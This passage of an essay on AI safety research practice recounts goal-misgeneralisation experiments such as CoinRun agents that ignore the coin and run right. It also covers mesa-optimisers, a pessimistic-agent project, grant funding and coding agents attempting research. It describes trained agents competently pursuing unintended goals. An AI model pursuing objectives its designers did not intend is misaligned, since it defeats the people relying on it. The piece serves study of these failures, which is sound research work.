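Edouard Harris extended Turner and colleagues' published work with advice from Turner. With a single agent, Harris's program computed POWER as Turner and colleagues had defined it, so nobody had to judge whether an approximation was acceptable. With two agents, Harris had to make new choices, such as which agent learns first. No theorem covered those choices, so it was a matter of opinion whether the results were still relevant to the original claim.

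Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, works with a team that trains agents to satisfy a condition he proposed. He can say at once whether a random choice counts as a lack of preference, because the definition is his. This saves time, but it leaves an important judgement to someone with a stake in the answer. It was another philosopher, Thorstad, who pressed the objection that such agents would be less useful.

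At Google DeepMind, a theorist and engineers worked on the same paper. Orseau, who had proved the interruptibility theorem with Armstrong, also co-wrote the gridworld suite that tested it. The group knew the theory well enough to adjust Rainbow for a cleaner test, though they still compared it with A2C, which the theorem does not cover. Everitt, who also co-wrote the suite, helped run a better-controlled comparison four years later. A laboratory that employs people for years has more chances to correct its work than a volunteer team that forms for four months.

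### Two teams at the same camp

The 2021 AI Safety Camp, where six teams worked online for the same four months, offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. One team approximated the pessimistic agent, and another set out to show that an agent can stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. The second team's members were Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator.

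Theorists had already described a narrower version of this worry. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues warned about mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, possibly not the one their designers intended. To demonstrate a mesa-optimiser, an experimenter has to show that the network contains such a search. Behaviour alone is not enough, since a network with a few fixed habits might take the same route through a level.

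The team therefore widened the claim and looked for objective robustness failures, in which an agent keeps its abilities outside the training environment but pursues the wrong objective. A model can fail this way without being a mesa-optimiser. Koch, Langosco and colleagues discussed both framings of the problem in a separate post. They later adopted Rohin Shah's proposed name, "goal misgeneralization", and stated that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

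The wider claim is less alarming than the original, but an experiment with an ordinary agent in an ordinary game can establish it. The change was also made openly, so readers could see what the experiment did not prove.

### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) credits the CoinRun demonstration to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey was on a different camp team, which was trying to interpret agents trained on the same game.

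In this demonstration, agents trained with the coin always next to the wall at the end of the level generally ran past it when it was elsewhere. They received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no other reward. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with enemies and obstacles, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The failure occurred with several random seeds.

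An agent can also miss the coin because it plays badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore separated runs in which the agent died or got stuck from runs in which it reached the end without the coin. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. The trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin may still have had a small influence on them.

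The failure was easy to reduce. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels (2,000 of the 100,000), agents went for the coin far more often, and a higher percentage helped further. The experiment is good evidence that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but a designer who knew which two goals were confused could have prevented most of it by changing a small share of the training levels.

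Langosco and colleagues then asked what the agent was pursuing instead. PPO trains a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to those values. If the actor had followed the critic's values, it would have stayed at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes the policy better than "go to the wall", although both had worked equally well in training.

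For other tests, the team built environments that theorists had already suggested online. Hubinger had proposed a maze with cheese always in the same corner, and Matthew Barnett one with keys and chests, in which only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

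The last example is less clearly a failure, because the training reward was consistent with both a preference for yellow things and a preference for lines, and training gave the agent no information about which one mattered.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation came after the first version of the paper, when David Krueger joined. His unit tests had shown short-sighted learners becoming far-sighted. He proposed comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule that maps what it sees to a move. Orseau then tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

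A script generated those paths, however, so this tested the definition rather than a trained agent. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so they could not apply it to CoinRun. Like the pessimism team, they had a formal theory that they could not use in their main experiment, but unlike that team's, their demonstration did not depend on the theory.

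### What the comparison can support

| | Pessimism team | Goal misgeneralisation team |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A particular agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event | A competent agent can pursue the wrong goal |
| What the team had to build | A new learning algorithm | Altered levels of published games |
| Help from theorists | The agent's designer as mentor | Feedback from Hubinger and Shah, and later a formal definition from Krueger |
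| Outcome | A summary and code | A paper at ICML, a leading conference, in 2022 |

The projects probably turned out differently more because of the two claims than because of the people. The goal misgeneralisation team needed only one convincing example, while the pessimism team would have had to invent an algorithm and prove that Cohen and Hutter's guarantees carried over to it in four months. The goal misgeneralisation team also had an existing set of games, open training code and help from people outside the original team. The pessimism team did get its algorithm to work on a grid, which may have been as much as anyone could reasonably expect.

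This is only one pair of teams, and no study isolates team structure as a cause of success or failure in this kind of work. Such a study would be hard to run. If half of projects succeeded under one arrangement and a quarter under another, researchers would need about 58 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At six teams per camp, that would take nearly 20 camps, and the researchers would also have to assign the claims to teams at random.

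People seldom write up unfinished projects, which makes the record harder to interpret. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) is an exception. It lists the projects from a three-month fellowship that Nora and Dusan ran in 2023 with 18 researchers, mostly from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy, and 11 mentors. A few of the researchers worked without a mentor. One entry reads "no written work submitted", and without the list an outsider would probably never have heard of that project. The organisers required three progress reports from each fellow and believe this improved the amount and quality of the written results, but they had no comparison group.

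### What others did with the result

A demonstration in a standard game with public code is easy for other people to build on. Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and tried a different remedy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that avoided the failure even though the coin was always at the end in training. That agent kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward. Langosco and colleagues' agents couldn't keep learning during testing, so the results don't conflict.

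Shah and colleagues had also described a gridworld in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for every tree it chops. Trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. Their agent first learned to chop as fast as possible, which left it with almost no reward for a long time.

The original code for the tree gridworld, an environment used to study goal misgeneralization, was not released. In 2024, a participant in a course run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, rebuilt the environment as a game called TreeChop. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* describes the work, which required learning a new programming language, drawing the graphics and resolving conflicts between old software packages. The training procedure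 came from Langosco and colleagues' public code. The participant had hoped to reproduce the original finding and then examine the agent's network, but reduced the project to building a working environment and an agent that could train in it.

TreeChop reproduces the environment but not yet the result. It also replaces the original's simple coded grid with drawn images, and the original learning algorithm with PPO, a related one. If the agent never overharvested, it would be hard to know whether one of these changes was responsible.

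Another researcher tried to use the camp team's maze to study how an agent's values develop during training. In a funding application on Manifund, a website for research proposals, the researcher reports that the results were too simple to publish. The reward rose very suddenly, with only subtle changes in the agent's strategy. The code and the network were also complicated and slow to work with. The researcher also complains that earlier work on the subject was either purely theoretical or purely empirical.

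Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two. They used small mazes in which an agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each stage of training took 3 million steps, compared with 200 million for the CoinRun agent, so they could train many more agents. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

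The researchers first checked whether the agents had anything like stable preferences. They scored each object much as chess ratings score players, then used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in pairs left out of the calculation. The predictions were right about 90% of the time. Training had not required stable preferences, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

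Shape usually mattered more than colour. A preference learned in the first stage often survived the second, even when the second goal shared neither colour nor shape with the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings can rely on its existing preference for red and may learn little about rings. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

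Brown and Young also devised a theory of these results, called latent policy gradients, which represents an agent's preferences by a few numbers and uses only the sequence of goals to simulate how training would change them. They report that it predicts behaviour well, including for kinds of training sequence that they had not used to fit it. They did both the theory and the experiments, and they designed the theory for agents they could train, so nobody had to approve a substitute.

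The theory describes agents in coloured mazes, and there is still little evidence that it would apply elsewhere. The main analysis used one agent for each of 108 training sequences. The general patterns rest on many agents, but an odd preference in any one of them could be due to chance.

### Money and mentors

The sums were often small. The Long-Term Future Fund gave David Reber $3,273 to extend Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent at the camp, according to its grant report *May 2021* (2021). He had lowered his request after getting money from another source, so the grant was not his whole budget.

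Hubinger, who assessed the application, had "mixed feelings" about the planned demonstration. He suspected that the agent's guarantees would not hold in deep learning, because a designer cannot reliably control what kind of agent training produces. He recommended the grant largely because of Cohen's record, and because he expected Reber to learn from the project and go on to more theoretical work. So the funder never expected the experiment to settle much about the theory.

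The same report describes other ways to pay for engineering. The fund gave $48,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI for two research engineers who ran experiments for its researchers. Hubinger noted that a bad engineer can be worse than none, but thought the risk was lower when engineers work mostly on their own. The fund also gave $85,000 to AI Safety Camp. Oliver Habryka assessed that application. The former participants he contacted reported substantial benefits and no noticeable harm, but he was still worried about the lack of mentorship.

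Computing cost little by comparison. TreeChop estimated that renting the kind of processor Langosco and colleagues used would cost about £45 for 30 hours. Access could still be a constraint. The fund noted that Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge had about two graphics processors per student, enough for about 11 runs of CoinRun training in a week. That would cover a main experiment with a few random seeds but leave little for controls.

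### A year without enough concrete problems

Theorists who work without experiments can have the opposite problem of never reaching a question precise enough to test. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) is a conversation about a year-long project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work on AI safety. The team, which grew from three people to six, first hoped to explain why an AI system's abilities might extend to new situations when its good behaviour does not, and later tried to understand goal-directed thinking in an idealised form.

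Kwa says the project did not generate enough concrete problems. The team would examine an idea for a few days or months, decide it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it, having learned very little. Their mentor, Nate Soares, met them for about four hours a day, one week in six. He kept most of his detailed ideas to himself because he feared they would help people build more capable AI, so the team had to guess which simplifications he would accept. Another member thought they had often wasted months on work he did not find promising.

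Other members disagreed with parts of this account. Jeremy Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and that turning vague questions into concrete ones was the skill they were there to learn. Another member found the problems concrete enough to work on. But Gillen also called the project a failure if judged by whether it solved any part of the problem.

In one example from the conversation, a team member wanted an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing the meaning of its goal. The solution was to describe the world as a network of linked variables, so that the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. A colleague noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. Fixing this led to a harder problem, because the agent then had to predict its own future planning. Most versions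 were small enough to program, but the team worked through them on paper. A program might have exposed some faults sooner, but it would not have shown whether the model captured what the team cared about.

Kwa had also talked to Chan about research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. That research also began with a puzzle: theorems implied that such inference was impossible, yet people seemed to do it every day. Researchers there moved on to mathematics and experiments fairly quickly. Kwa guesses that this was because their problem was simpler, rather than because of how they worked.

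Funders have begun to ask for theory and experiments together. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a call for research from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes problems that need "both theoretical advances and empirical testing". One concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can find the right answer. Theorists have developed newer versions that involve chance, but experiments have mostly used something closer to the original, so AISI asks researchers to implement a newer version and measure how well it works. To make experiments faster, AISI also asks for settings in which a small model can stand in for a large one, but it leaves applicants to decide when the substitution is acceptable.

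### Whether coding agents remove the bottleneck

Much of the labour in these projects was ordinary programming, which AI agents can increasingly do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

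Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and newer models may do better. But they show that finishing the engineering does not guarantee an acceptable answer to the research question.

Coding agents could help a lot with the experiments described here. They might have saved weeks of work on software conflicts in TreeChop. They could also add the simpler agent that the pessimism experiment lacked for comparison, and train the many agents needed to test the power-seeking theorem. These are well-defined tasks, and the main reason to skip them is the time they take.

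Choosing a substitute for an idealised agent is a different task from programming it, because a program can run perfectly and still lack the property that the theorem is about. Easier programming would also produce more substitutes to assess. The pessimistic agent would make a good test case. Coding agents and human engineers could each propose several substitutes for it, and someone who knows Cohen and Hutter's proofs could judge them without being told who wrote which.
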